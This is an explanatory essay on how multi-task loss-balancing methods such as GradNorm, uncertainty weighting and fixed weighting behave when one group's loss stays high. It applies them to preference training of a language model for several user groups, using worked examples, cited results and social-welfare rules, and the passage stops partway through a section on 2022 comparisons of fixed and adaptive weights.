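# What research on balancing losses across tasks implies for aligning one model to many user groups

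## One model, many groups: the problem and its vocabulary

Multi-task learning means training one machine-learning model on several tasks at once, such as recognising the objects in a photograph and estimating how far away they are. The tasks share most of the model, so whoever trains it has to decide how much weight to give each one. Developers of language models face the same decision when they train one model on the preferences of several groups of users. In both settings, the loss measures how badly the model currently does on a task or for a group, and a common policy is to give more weight to whichever loss is highest. Whether this helps a group depends on why its loss is high. A neglected group may catch up once it has more weight. But some losses cannot fall any further, and then the extra weight does not help the group and can make the model much worse for everyone else.

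### Shared parameters and weighted losses

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises that loss fastest, so a training step moves them a little way in the opposite direction. With several tasks, the trainer usually adds the losses up first. In the notation of He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks*, training looks for

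$$\min_{\theta_{sh},\,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i\,\ell_i(\theta_{sh},\theta_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss of task $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight, with all weights summing to one. All tasks share the parameters $\theta_{sh}$, while only task $i$ uses $\theta_i$. Each training step changes the shared parameters by $-\eta\sum_i\alpha_i\nabla\ell_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The length of $\alpha_i\nabla\ell_i$ is the task's learning signal, which measures how strongly the task pushes on the shared parameters. Keeping the weights constant is called fixed weighting, or scalarisation. Loss balancing is any way of choosing the weights, including methods that change them during training. *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) points out that drawing a task's examples more often also raises its learning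 signal.

A step that follows task $i$'s gradient alone changes the loss of task $j$ by roughly $-\eta\alpha_i\langle\nabla\ell_i,\nabla\ell_j\rangle$. If that inner product is negative, the step that helps task $i$ hurts task $j$. *CRLoMTL* (2026) describes the negative sign as a common indicator of task conflict. Negative transfer occurs when sharing a model leaves a task worse off than it would be with its own model. A model is Pareto optimal when no task can improve without another getting worse. Many models usually meet that condition, and the task weights help determine which one training reaches.

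Losses also differ for reasons unrelated to how well a task is going. A task's scale is the units of its loss. Recording distances in centimetres instead of metres multiplies a squared error by 10,000 without making the prediction harder. A task's difficulty is how hard its loss is to reduce, whatever the units. The two are easy to confuse because difficulty also affects the level at which a loss settles. In *Multi Task Denoiser Training for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2025), losses settled at different levels because some tasks were harder, and the tasks with small losses stopped contributing early and ended up worse than when trained alone. One of the paper's remedies is to divide each task's loss by the value it reached in an earlier run. User groups whose preferences enter through the same loss function share its units, so a gap between their losses needs another explanation.

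### Training on preferences

Most preference data consist of pairwise comparisons. A person sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, and picks one. The usual way to model the choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns every response a reward $r$ and assumes

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, people are equally likely to prefer either one, and if the rewards differ by 2, people prefer the higher-reward response about 88% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model to the comparisons by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for moving far from a reference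 model, which is normally the language model as it was before this stage.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does without the separate reward model. Their derivation starts from the fact that the best solution to the penalised reward problem has a known form, which they invert to write the reward in terms of the language model itself. Substituting that into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that can train the language model directly:

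$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The average runs over the comparisons, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps $\pi_\theta$ close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The two models are identical at the start, so the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693, which is the loss from giving each response an even chance of being preferred. The gradient already does some balancing, because it weights each comparison in proportion to $\sigma(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the reward implicit in the model. That factor is one half at the start and approaches one for pairs the model confidently misorders and zero for pairs it confidently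 orders correctly. A group whose choices contradict the model's current ordering therefore has more weight per comparison, even before any group weights are adjusted.

With several groups, the total becomes $\sum_g\alpha_g\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)$, where $\mathcal{D}_g$ holds the comparisons from group $g$. This is the multi-task objective with groups in place of tasks, and Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) work with it in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. Pooling all the data and ignoring groups also sets the weights, because each group is then weighted by its share of the comparisons. A group that supplied 5% of them gets a weight of 0.05.

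Pooling also means that a developer who thinks of reward modelling as estimation has in effect adopted a rule for settling disputes. The standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one true reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the disagreements are real, Bradley-Terry training with unlimited data and no restriction on the reward function ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking, which is close to an eighteenth-century voting rule, favours answers that most people find acceptable against most alternatives and marks down polarising ones.

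### What a loss is made of

He and colleagues split the expected loss of a model $\theta$ into three parts:

$$\ell(\theta)=\big[\ell(\theta)-c\big]+\big[c-f\big]+f$$

In this formula, $c$ is the lowest loss that the kind of model in use (for instance, a network of fixed size) can reach, and $f$ is the lowest loss that any model can reach. Better training or more data could remove the estimation error, $\ell(\theta)-c$, and a more capable model could remove the approximation error, $c-f$. The sum of these two errors is the excess risk. The remaining loss, $f$, is the irreducible error, or floor, which exists because the labels themselves are noisy or contradictory.

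For comparison data, the floor is easy to calculate. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group prefers concise answers of 20 to 35 words and another prefers detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, both with 85% consistency. The third prefers a technical, formal style, with 80% consistency. If consistency is the chance that a given label follows the group's taste, the best possible predictor assigns exactly that probability, and its average loss is $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is about 0.42 for the first two groups and 0.50 for the formal one. The formal group would therefore have the highest loss even if each group had its own perfect model.

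A trainer can equalise losses here only by making the other two groups worse by 0.08. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, proved the corresponding result for classification and regression errors. When the floors of two groups differ, no model can equalise their expected errors without further information or some added error relative to the best possible predictor. They split error into slightly different terms (bias, variance and noise) and give a remedy for each. A more flexible model reduces bias, more samples reduce variance, and noise falls only if someone measures additional variables. The last remedy is important for preferences because it means a floor depends on the information the model receives.

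### Why a group's loss stays high

A group's loss can stay high for any of four reasons. Giving the group more weight reliably helps with only one of them, too little training, and even then a shortage of data limits how much it helps.

A group's loss may be high because the model has trained too little on that group or because the group has too little data. Ramesh and colleagues name imbalanced data and groups that are harder to learn as likely sources of gaps between groups. If a group contributed 5% of the comparisons and its members agree with one another, its loss is high because it has had little influence on training, and a larger weight fixes that. But if the group has only a few hundred comparisons, a larger weight mostly teaches the model those particular comparisons, and the loss on new ones may not fall. Chen and colleagues suggest plotting a group's error against the number of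 its samples $n$. They find that such curves follow $an^{-b}+\delta$ well, where $\delta$ is the level the error approaches with unlimited data. A curve that is still falling is a reason to collect more data. They also warn that $\delta$ is often hard to estimate from a finite sample, so a curve that looks flat is weaker evidence than it seems that more data won't help.

Alternatively, the members of the group disagree with each other, which raises the floor on the group's loss, and changing the group's weight cannot lower that floor. The right remedy depends on the kind of disagreement, which ordinary data do not reveal. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous A-or-B labels identify only the average leaning. An even split could come from people who answer at random, from two camps with fixed and opposite views, or from people who think the answers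 equally good and had to pick one. Repeating questions to the same people separates the camps from the other two cases. The rate at which two different annotators disagree, minus the rate at which one annotator contradicts their own earlier label, is exactly half of the persistent disagreement, which the paper defines as the variance between annotators in their average answer, with answers coded as +1 and −1. If different people disagree half the time and individuals contradict themselves a tenth of the time, most of the split is lasting. Allowing annotators to abstain exposes the forced choices. Random noise can then be averaged out, lasting camps call for personalisation, and where people have no strict preference the remedy is to ask again or abstain. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data built to match their theorems, but the limit on what anonymous labels can identify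 is mathematical, so collecting more of them would not remove it.

The third cause is conflict with another group over the same answer. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, give the example of controversial social questions, where some users want directness and others want the model to avoid harm and stereotypes. In the simplest version, group 1 always prefers response A, group 2 always prefers B, and the model cannot tell who is asking. If the model gives probability $p$ to "A is better", group 1's loss is $-\log p$ and group 2's is $-\log(1-p)$. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the weighted sum is smallest at $p=w$. Equal weights give both groups a loss of 0.693. Raising group 1's weight to 0.9 lowers its loss to 0.105 but raises group 2's to 2.303, so the plain average rises from 0.693 to 1.204. Increasing a group's weight does reduce its loss here,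 but only by increasing the other group's.

Conflict is also the cause that the loss decomposition handles worst. The members of each group in the example never contradict each other, so a model could suit that group perfectly and its loss floor is zero. All of the group's loss therefore counts as estimation error, as if training had stopped too soon. A balancing method based on excess risk, like the one He and colleagues propose, discounts noisy labels but does not distinguish a group in conflict from a neglected one. A better check is to train a model for that group alone and measure how much worse the shared model does on the group. This difference is the group's regret. If regret is large and the groups' gradients point in opposing directions, more training is unlikely to solve the problem.

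Finally, a group's loss may stay high because of the model's capacity or its rules. A small model may lack the capacity to write well in a group's language, in which case extra weight on that group can only take capacity from other groups. Cai and colleagues count legal and institutional constraints among the things that can conflict with user preferences, and a developer may also have decided that the model will refuse certain requests. A group that wants those requests answered will keep a high loss for as long as the rule holds. If the rule is enforced only through training examples, a large enough weight on the group could weaken it, and the loss would then fall because the model had started answering requests the developer wanted refused. The penalty for moving away from the reference model is a milder limit. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey,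 Tamez and Roth, 2026) bounds how far the trained model may move from the reference by a fixed radius, and at radius zero only the reference itself is allowed, regardless of anyone's preferences.

### Four rules for choosing a model

Diagnosis narrows the options, but when groups' preferences really conflict, someone still has to choose among them. Welfare economists have long used social welfare functions, which score everyone's utilities together, to compare possible outcomes. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, propose using these functions in AI systems. Four rules recur in work on groups of users. The utilitarian rule maximizes total satisfaction. The Nash rule maximizes the product of the groups' gains over a fallback, such as the model before preference training. The maximin rule maximizes the satisfaction of the worst-off group. The leximin rule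 does the same and breaks ties by the second-worst-off group, then the third, and so on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* illustrates how maximin and leximin differ. Maximin ranks the distributions (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6) equally, since the worst-off party gets 1 in each. Leximin ranks the third highest and the first lowest. The difference matters when nothing can raise the worst-off group's level, because maximin then gives no reason to improve any other group's.

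The rules correspond loosely to ways of setting weights. If loss is a fair measure of dissatisfaction, equal and constant weights follow the utilitarian rule. Maximin puts the weight on the group with the highest loss until another overtakes it. Ramesh and colleagues do this by minimising the largest group loss, though they acknowledge that it may be too conservative and lower average performance. Which group gets the weight also depends on what the rule measures. In the simulation with three tastes, the formal group at its floor of 0.50 has the highest loss but zero excess risk, so a maximin trainer would weight it heavily if the rule measured loss and not at all if it measured excess risk.

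### Where the comparison with tasks holds, and where it fails

The comparison between tasks and user groups is mathematically sound. Ramesh and colleagues say the groups in their method may be populations of users or topics such as mathematics and chemistry, and the algorithm is the same for both. Results about gradients, floors and weights carry over from tasks to groups fairly easily.

The idea of what a trainer may give up on does not carry over from tasks to user groups. An engineer can drop a task with hopeless labels without wronging anyone, but users have moral claims on how a system treats them. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argues that the operation of an AI system has to be justifiable to the people it affects, and that the principles used to align it should come out of fair processes. On that view, showing that a group's loss has reached its floor settles only the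 technical question of whether more weight would help. The developer still owes the group an explanation of why its members get less, and perhaps a remedy of another kind. Individual members arguably have these claims too, and a group average can hide badly served people just as a pooled average can hide badly served groups.

Loss is also a poorer measure for people than for tasks. A comparison records which answer someone chose but gives little direct evidence of how much the choice mattered to them. Brodkey and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which people always choose the answer they like better, however slightly, so their choices carry no information about how strongly they prefer it. Two groups can therefore have the same loss when one is mildly annoyed and the other has lost something important.

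The remaining difference is that each task in the multi-task objective above has its own parameters, so two tasks compete only for the shared part of the model. Groups of users compete for the output itself when the model receives no sign of who is asking. If it receives that information, much of the conflict may disappear. Brodkey and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types of user and two answers, where each type gets a utility of 1 from its favourite answer and 0 from the other. Every policy that treats all users alike, including one that flips a coin, has an average utility of 1/2. A policy that receives the user's type and gives that type's favourite answer has an average utility of 1. Ramesh and colleagues likewise add the group's identity to the prompt.

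Some evidence suggests that conditioning on the group helps outside toy cases. Using human ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues compared a group-conditioned policy with Nash learning from human feedback, which serves everyone the same mix of responses. They measured distortion, the average utility of the best single mix for a group divided by the average utility the policy achieved for that group, so lower is better. For the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08 with group information and 1.28 without. However, rating four coffees is much simpler than open-ended conversation, and the system needs the group information when it answers. People also belong to several groups at once, so $K$ groups can produce up to $2^K$ combinations, too many to train separately. Their algorithm addresses this problem. But if members of a group want different things, a model that receives the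 group label still has to compromise among them.

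## GradNorm and uncertainty weighting: opposite responses to a loss that stays high

Some developers let an algorithm set the task weights instead of diagnosing each high loss. Two widely used algorithms, GradNorm and uncertainty weighting, come from computer vision and adjust the weights throughout training, using little more than the losses and their gradients. If one task's loss stays high while the others fall, GradNorm increases that task's influence on the shared parameters, whereas uncertainty weighting reduces it.

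### GradNorm

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2018), in *GradNorm*, start from the idea that well-balanced tasks learn at similar rates. Each task begins with a weight of 1, and every training step then adjusts the weights as follows:

1. Measure each task's learning signal, $G_i=\lVert\nabla_W w_iL_i\rVert$. To save computation, $W$ is usually only the last layer of parameters that the tasks share.
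2. Divide the task's current loss by its loss at the start, $L_i(t)/L_i(0)$, and then divide that ratio by its average over all tasks. The result, $r_i$, is above 1 for a task that has made less progress than average.
3. Set a target of $\bar G\,r_i^{\alpha}$ for the task's learning signal, where $\bar G$ is the average signal over all tasks.
4. Change the weights to reduce $\sum_i|G_i-\bar G\,r_i^{\alpha}|$, holding the targets constant, and rescale them so that they sum to the number of tasks.

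When the trainer sets $\alpha$ to zero, every task has the same target gradient length, so GradNorm only evens out the gradients. Larger values of $\alpha$ raise the target for tasks that lag behind. GradNorm therefore handles scale and difficulty separately, since dividing by the initial loss cancels the units and $\alpha$ controls how much a slow task's target rises.

In the GradNorm paper's toy problem, a small network learns several functions of the form $\sigma_i\tanh((B+\epsilon_i)x)$, where all tasks share the matrix $B$, each has its own $\epsilon_i$, and $\sigma_i$ sets only the output's scale. With two tasks at $\sigma=1$ and $\sigma=100$, the squared errors differ by a factor of about 10,000, and under equal weights the large task keeps the network from learning the small one. GradNorm raised the small task's weight and reached a lower test loss, with each task's loss measured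 as a fraction of its initial value. The same happened with ten tasks. Because these tasks differ only in scale, the experiment doesn't show how GradNorm handles a task that cannot improve.

The main benchmark used about 90,000 images of rooms, from which a network estimated depth, the positions of key points in the room's layout, and surface normals (the direction each surface faces). These are the test errors for the larger of two networks:

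| Training method | Depth (m) | Key points | Normals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.689 | 8.39 | 0.142 |
| Equal weights | 0.658 | 8.39 | 0.155 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0.649 | 8.00 | 0.158 |
| GradNorm, $\alpha=1.5$ | 0.629 | 7.73 | 0.139 |

GradNorm reduced the weight on depth to below 0.10. Compared with equal weights, the training loss on depth ended much higher, but the test error fell by about 5%. The model had probably been overfitting on depth, so reducing the weight on an easy task can help that task too.

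Another experiment is closer to the problem of a group that cannot improve. A network located points such as the eyes and nose in photographs of faces, and also classified gender, smiling, glasses and head pose. For glasses and pose, it soon settled on always giving the most common answer. The error rates were 8.1% for glasses and 38.9% for pose under equal weights, uncertainty weighting and GradNorm. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that GradNorm tends to keep raising the weights of stuck tasks, and they suggest detecting them during training and leaving them out of the weight update. GradNorm still did best on the remaining tasks, perhaps because $\alpha$ was only 0.2 or 0.3. At $\alpha=0.2$, a task with eight times another's loss ratio has a target only 1.5 times as large.

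### Uncertainty weighting

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, begin with a statistical model of the labels. They assume that each label equals the correct prediction plus Gaussian noise, whose variance $s_i^2$ is the same for every input but can differ between tasks. If $L_i$ is the squared error, the negative log-likelihood of task $i$ is, up to a constant,

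$$\frac{L_i}{2s_i^2}+\log s_i$$

Training adjusts $s_i$ along with the rest of the model. A larger $s_i$ lowers the task's weight, $1/(2s_i^2)$, and the logarithm keeps $s_i$ from growing without limit.

The best $s_i$ for a given loss follows from setting the derivative to zero:

$$-\frac{L_i}{s_i^3}+\frac{1}{s_i}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s_i^2=L_i$$

The task's weight is then $1/(2L_i)$. For classification, Kendall and colleagues use an approximation that leads to $L_i/s_i^2+\log s_i$. This is smallest when $s_i^2=2L_i$, which gives the same weight.

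Substituting the best $s_i$ into the formula for squared error gives $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\log L_i$, so uncertainty weighting at these values minimises the sum of the logarithms of the losses. Changing a task's units only adds a constant to the logarithm of its loss, so the gradient stays the same. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) derives this invariance for uncertainty weighting. In practice, $s_i$ takes time to adjust, so the weights lag behind $1/(2L_i)$. *Dual-Balancing for Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this delay by taking the logarithm of each loss directly.

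Uncertainty weighting minimises a sum of logarithms, which is equivalent to minimising the product of the losses, so a small improvement counts most for the task whose loss is already lowest. Cutting a loss from 0.2 to 0.1 counts as much as cutting another from 4 to 2. The Nash rule also uses a product, but it has the opposite effect because it maximises gains, which gives the most weight to a small improvement for the group that has gained least.

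Uncertainty weighting did well on the paper's own benchmark, in which one network labelled each pixel's class in street scenes, separated individual objects and estimated inverse depth. On small versions of the images, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 59.4% for a model trained on labelling alone, 50.1% with equal weights, 62.8% with the best fixed weights from a search, and 63.4% with uncertainty weighting. Errors on the other two tasks were also lowest with uncertainty weighting. Much of the gain over equal weights may come from correcting for units, since the losses were quite different kinds of quantity. At the end of training on full-size images, the weights were 43 for labelling, 1 for depth and 0.16 for separating objects.

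### The same stuck task under both methods

Suppose two tasks both started with a loss of 1, and one is stuck at 0.8 while the other has fallen to 0.1. With $\alpha=1.5$, GradNorm's target gradient norm for the stuck task is about 22.6 times the other's ($(0.8/0.1)^{1.5}$). The weights may have to differ by even more, because a task that has stopped improving often has a small gradient. If the stuck task's unweighted gradient norm is a tenth of the other's, its weight must be about 226 times as large to match the ratio of the targets. Since the two weights sum to 2, they would be about 1.99 and 0.01.

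Uncertainty weighting gives the same two tasks weights of 0.625 and 5, so the stuck task gets one eighth the weight of the other. If the losses were 4 and 0.25, the weights would be 0.125 and 2.

GradNorm treats the high loss as slow learning, and uncertainty weighting treats it as noise. Either could be right, but neither method distinguishes the two cases. GradNorm uses the ratio of the current loss to the initial loss, which can stay at 0.8 because the task needs more training or because the loss cannot fall any further. In uncertainty weighting, Kendall and colleagues intend $s_i$ to measure only label noise, not uncertainty that more data would remove. But the best $s_i^2$ equals the entire loss, including any part that more training would remove. They also found that the uncertainty term generally fell during training, which would not happen if it measured only label noise.

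In the experiment on faces, uncertainty weighting moved weight towards locating facial points and away from classification, while GradNorm did the reverse. On the higher-resolution images, the error in classifying gender was 18.6% with equal weights, 14.4% with GradNorm and 38.1% with uncertainty weighting. The high loss on gender had been a sign of too little training, which uncertainty weighting made worse. Glasses and pose never improved under any method, so GradNorm's extra weight on them achieved nothing. A single dataset thus contained tasks that needed opposite treatment. GradNorm should do worst when labels are noisy, and He and colleagues' experiments with injected noise test this case.

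The choice of method often matters much less when every task can learn reasonably well. Lin and colleagues reran many methods on a smaller set of room images and compared them with models trained separately on each task. On average, GradNorm performed 1.24% worse than the separate models, uncertainty weighting 1.52% worse and equal weights 1.78% worse, with variation between runs of up to 0.45 points.

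### Giving hard tasks priority

Guo, Haque and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Task Prioritization for Multitask Learning*, favour hard tasks explicitly. They measure difficulty by a performance score $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, averaged over recent training steps. The task's weight is

$$-(1-\kappa)^{\gamma}\log\kappa$$

where $\gamma$ controls how strongly the method favours hard tasks. With $\gamma=1$, a task at 20% accuracy gets about 122 times the weight of a task at 90%. Using a score instead of a loss avoids the problem of units, but a low score has as many possible causes as a high loss.

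Guo and colleagues trained one network to classify images, outline people, detect people and locate their joints (pose estimation), which was the hardest of the four tasks. Compared with equal weights, their method raised the pose score from 47.7 to 56.1 and the detection score from 75.3 to 79.3, and the other two scores rose slightly. Uncertainty weighting scored 48.7 on pose and 65.0 on detection. When they reversed their rule to favour easy tasks, the pose score fell to 32.9, which shows that pose estimation needed more training.

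Even here, strengthening the preference for hard tasks by raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 2 lowered all four scores, including pose, which fell from 56.1 to 54.3. A fixed weight of 0.97 on pose gave a pose score of 56.0, almost the same as the adaptive method's, but detection dropped to 65.9. By then, additional weight could do little for pose, the hardest task, but could still substantially lower another task's score.

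*AdNanny* (2026) applies the idea to a language model that handles several advertising tasks. It sets each task's weight in proportion to $(1-M)^{\alpha}$, where $M$ is the task's latest validation score and $\alpha$ is at least 1. At $\alpha=1.5$, the weights of tasks scoring 0.2 and 0.9 would differ 22.6-fold, as in the GradNorm example. The stated purpose is to direct training towards tasks with room to improve, but $1-M$ measures the distance to a perfect score, which may be unattainable.

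### How newer methods treat scale and difficulty

Differences in scale are now fairly easy to remove. A trainer can divide each loss by its initial value, by its value in an earlier run (as *Multi Task Denoiser Training for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* does), or by its current value, which amounts to taking the logarithm. Dividing by a constant keeps a task's weight fixed, whereas taking the logarithm increases the weight as the loss falls. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues blame this increase for the instability of uncertainty weighting in their toy problem, because falling losses raised all the weights and therefore the effective step size.

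Methods differ more in how they handle difficulty. Uncertainty weighting is still used. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Multi-Task Bioacoustic Classification of Bird Species* (2026), for example, compares adaptive and fixed weights for identifying birds and their types of call. *TAT* (2025), on restoring medical images, estimates a separate uncertainty for each image so that the weights can vary within a task. *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) computes the weights from a softmax of the inverse losses, which turns them into positive shares that sum to one. A temperature controls how unequal the shares are. With losses of 4 and 0.25, the low-loss task would get about 43 times the weight of the other at a temperature of 1, and about twice the weight at a temperature of 5.

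Other recent methods also focus training on the task that is behind. *Towards Compact Autonomous Driving Perception with Balanced Learning and Multi-sensor Fusion* (2026) adapts GradNorm to a driving model with two sets of shared layers. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a language model for materials science, sets the scale of the total loss by the larger of two losses and includes the smaller one only through a bounded function. Training then keeps concentrating on whichever loss stays high. This is sensible if that loss will eventually fall, but a loss that is already as low as it can go could remain the larger one until training ends.

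LDC-MTL, the method in *Scalable Bilevel Loss Balancing for Multi-Task Learning* (2025), explicitly aims to bring task losses close together, without requiring them to be equal. It first normalises the losses, using their initial values or logarithms. An inner problem then trains the model on the weighted losses, and an outer problem adjusts the weights to shrink the gaps between losses. The method avoids the extra time and memory that many gradient-based methods need for each additional task, which would be useful with many user groups. But if the lowest achievable loss differs between two groups, the gap can close completely only when the better-off group's loss rises.

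Dai, Fei and Lu (2023) come closer to the quantity a trainer needs in *Improvable Gap Balancing for Multi-Task Learning*, where they propose weighting each task by the gap between its current loss and the loss it should finally reach. Their simpler algorithm sets that final loss to zero for every task, even though they note that losses usually settle above zero because data and model capacity are limited. It also applies its weights to the logarithms of the losses, which divides each task's gradient by its current loss. For the tasks at 0.8 and 0.1, the algorithm gives the stuck task about twice the weight, but after this division its effective weight is only about a quarter of the other's.

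The second algorithm uses a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the weights. At each step, the agent's reward is the smallest decline in loss among the tasks, relative to each task's normal level. If one task's loss can't fall any further, the reward can hardly rise above zero. The agent still loses reward when another task gets worse, but it gains almost nothing when another task improves. Maximin has the same weakness, which leximin corrects.

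Like the loss, the length of a task's gradient can be a poor guide to how much a model still has to learn from that task. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on several tasks at once. In one model, programming had squared gradient lengths up to 15 times those of a mathematics task but one of the smallest gains in reward. In a mix of three mathematics tasks, simple arithmetic had squared lengths up to 33 times those of the others but improved least in the second half of training.

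Wu and colleagues then drew examples more often from tasks with longer gradients. For the largest model, average accuracy fell from 62.0% to 60.5% on the varied tasks and from 69.7% to 66.0% on the mathematics tasks. Gradient length did tend to track progress within a single task, so the problem lies in comparing tasks. These results support evening out gradient lengths, as GradNorm does at $\alpha=0$, but not using gradient length to judge which task still has room to improve. The researchers did not test such a correction.

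### A user group whose loss stays high

User groups trained with DPO share a loss function and a starting loss of $\log 2$, so their losses don't need rescaling, and GradNorm's $r_i$ is a group's current loss divided by the average across groups. The groups can still differ in difficulty, and when a harder group's loss stays high, GradNorm raises its weight while uncertainty weighting lowers it.

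The effect can be small. In the simulation with three tastes, the loss floors are about 0.42 for two groups and 0.50 for the formal group. Once every group has reached its floor, GradNorm with $\alpha=1.5$ sets the formal group's target about 29% higher than the others', while uncertainty weighting makes its weight about 16% lower. A 22.6-fold difference would require much more unequal groups. If both groups had reached their floors, one group's labels would need to be about 99% predictable and the other's about 76%.

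But even a small adjustment can go to the wrong group. Suppose two groups both have a loss of 0.61. In the first, 70% of members prefer one answer and 30% the other on every question, so the loss can't go below 0.61. The second group's labels are 95% consistent, so its loss could fall to 0.20, but the model has barely trained on it. GradNorm sets the same target for both, which helps the second group but wastes training on the first. Uncertainty weighting reduces both weights equally, which wastes less training on the first group but leaves the second undertrained for longer. A developer who sees only these losses has no basis for choosing between the two methods.

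When groups conflict directly, the two methods lead to different models. In the earlier example, group 1 always prefers A and group 2 always prefers B. Suppose chance leaves $p$, the model's probability for "A is better", at 0.6 early in training, so the losses are 0.51 and 0.92. GradNorm with a positive $\alpha$ strengthens group 2's gradient and brings $p$ back towards 0.5. Uncertainty weighting gives group 1 a weight of 0.98 and group 2 a weight of 0.55, which moves $p$ further towards group 1. The product of the two losses is highest, at 0.48, when $p=0.5$ and falls to 0.24 at $p=0.9$, so the ideal version of uncertainty weighting, which minimises this product, keeps moving $p$ towards group 1. A small early lead would decide which group the model serves. Uncertainty weighting is therefore a risky default when groups want opposite things, even though it would protect everyone else from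 a group whose labels were just noisy.

GradNorm's compromise is fairer in that example, but the method would still give extra weight to a group whose loss could not fall. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues suggest leaving stuck tasks out of the weight update, which could work for such groups too. The developer could still train on the group's comparisons, holding its weight constant while the other weights adjust. That would limit the harm to other groups, but the developer would first have to establish that the group's loss cannot fall. A flat loss curve is not enough evidence, because a group with a very small weight can have one too.

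## Fixed weights against adaptive balancing: the 2022 tests

GradNorm and uncertainty weighting are two of many adaptive methods, which change the task weights or the gradients during training. In the papers that introduced them, these methods usually beat a plain sum of the losses. In 2022, two teams repeated the comparisons after tuning the plain sum as carefully as the adaptive methods, and most of the advantage disappeared. An adaptive method that only matches fixed weights is mainly a way of choosing a trade-off between user groups, which a developer could instead choose openly.

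### An unweighted sum with ordinary regularisation

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, trained models on the unweighted sum of the losses and added standard regularisation, meaning techniques that keep a model from memorising its training examples. They compared this with MGDA, IMTL, PCGrad and GradDrop, four methods that compute a separate gradient for each task and combine the gradients by a rule. They also tried random loss weighting, which draws new weights at random in every training step. On CelebA, a benchmark with 40 yes-or-no attributes to recognise in 200,000 photographs of faces, the results were:

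| Training method | Average test accuracy | Seconds per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | 90.90% | 287 |
| Random weights | 90.99% | 305 |
| GradDrop | 90.98% | 300 |
| PCGrad | 90.93% | 10,150 |
| IMTL | 90.93% | 361 |
| MGDA | 90.22% | 700 |

The margins of error were about 0.1 points, so only MGDA clearly differed from the other methods, and it did worse. No method clearly beat the unweighted sum at recognising pairs of overlaid digits or at interpreting street scenes, even though one street-scene loss was about ten times as large as the other. The same was true in reinforcement learning, where a simulated robot arm learned 10 or 50 tasks. With 50 tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the unweighted sum and nine days with PCGrad.

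Kurin and colleagues suggest that adaptive methods help mainly because they act as regularisers. When they removed the ordinary regularisation from the face experiment, the unweighted sum began to overfit earlier than the adaptive methods, but its best accuracy before that point was comparable. They also prove that MGDA can stop before the summed training loss reaches its minimum, because it stops wherever some weighted average of the task gradients is zero. For example, if one task's gradient is 3 and another's is −1, weights of 1/4 and 3/4 cancel them, so MGDA stops even though the sum of the losses could still fall. Stopping early in this way is a well-known way to limit overfitting.

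The result for random weights is the strongest evidence against the adaptive methods, because weights chosen without regard to the tasks did as well as weights computed from the tasks' gradients at every step. Kurin and colleagues present regularisation as only a partial explanation and acknowledge that the unweighted sum may do worse in settings they didn't test.

### Tracing the whole trade-off

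An adaptive method produces one model. If it differs from the equal-weights model, its trade-off between tasks may be better or just different. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, separated the two possibilities by training models with many fixed weightings. The models translated English into French and Chinese. The researchers set the French share of the training examples to nine values from 10% to 90% and tried six learning rates (step sizes) at each, which made 54 models. The best of these trace a curve showing how much Chinese translation quality a model has to give up for better French.

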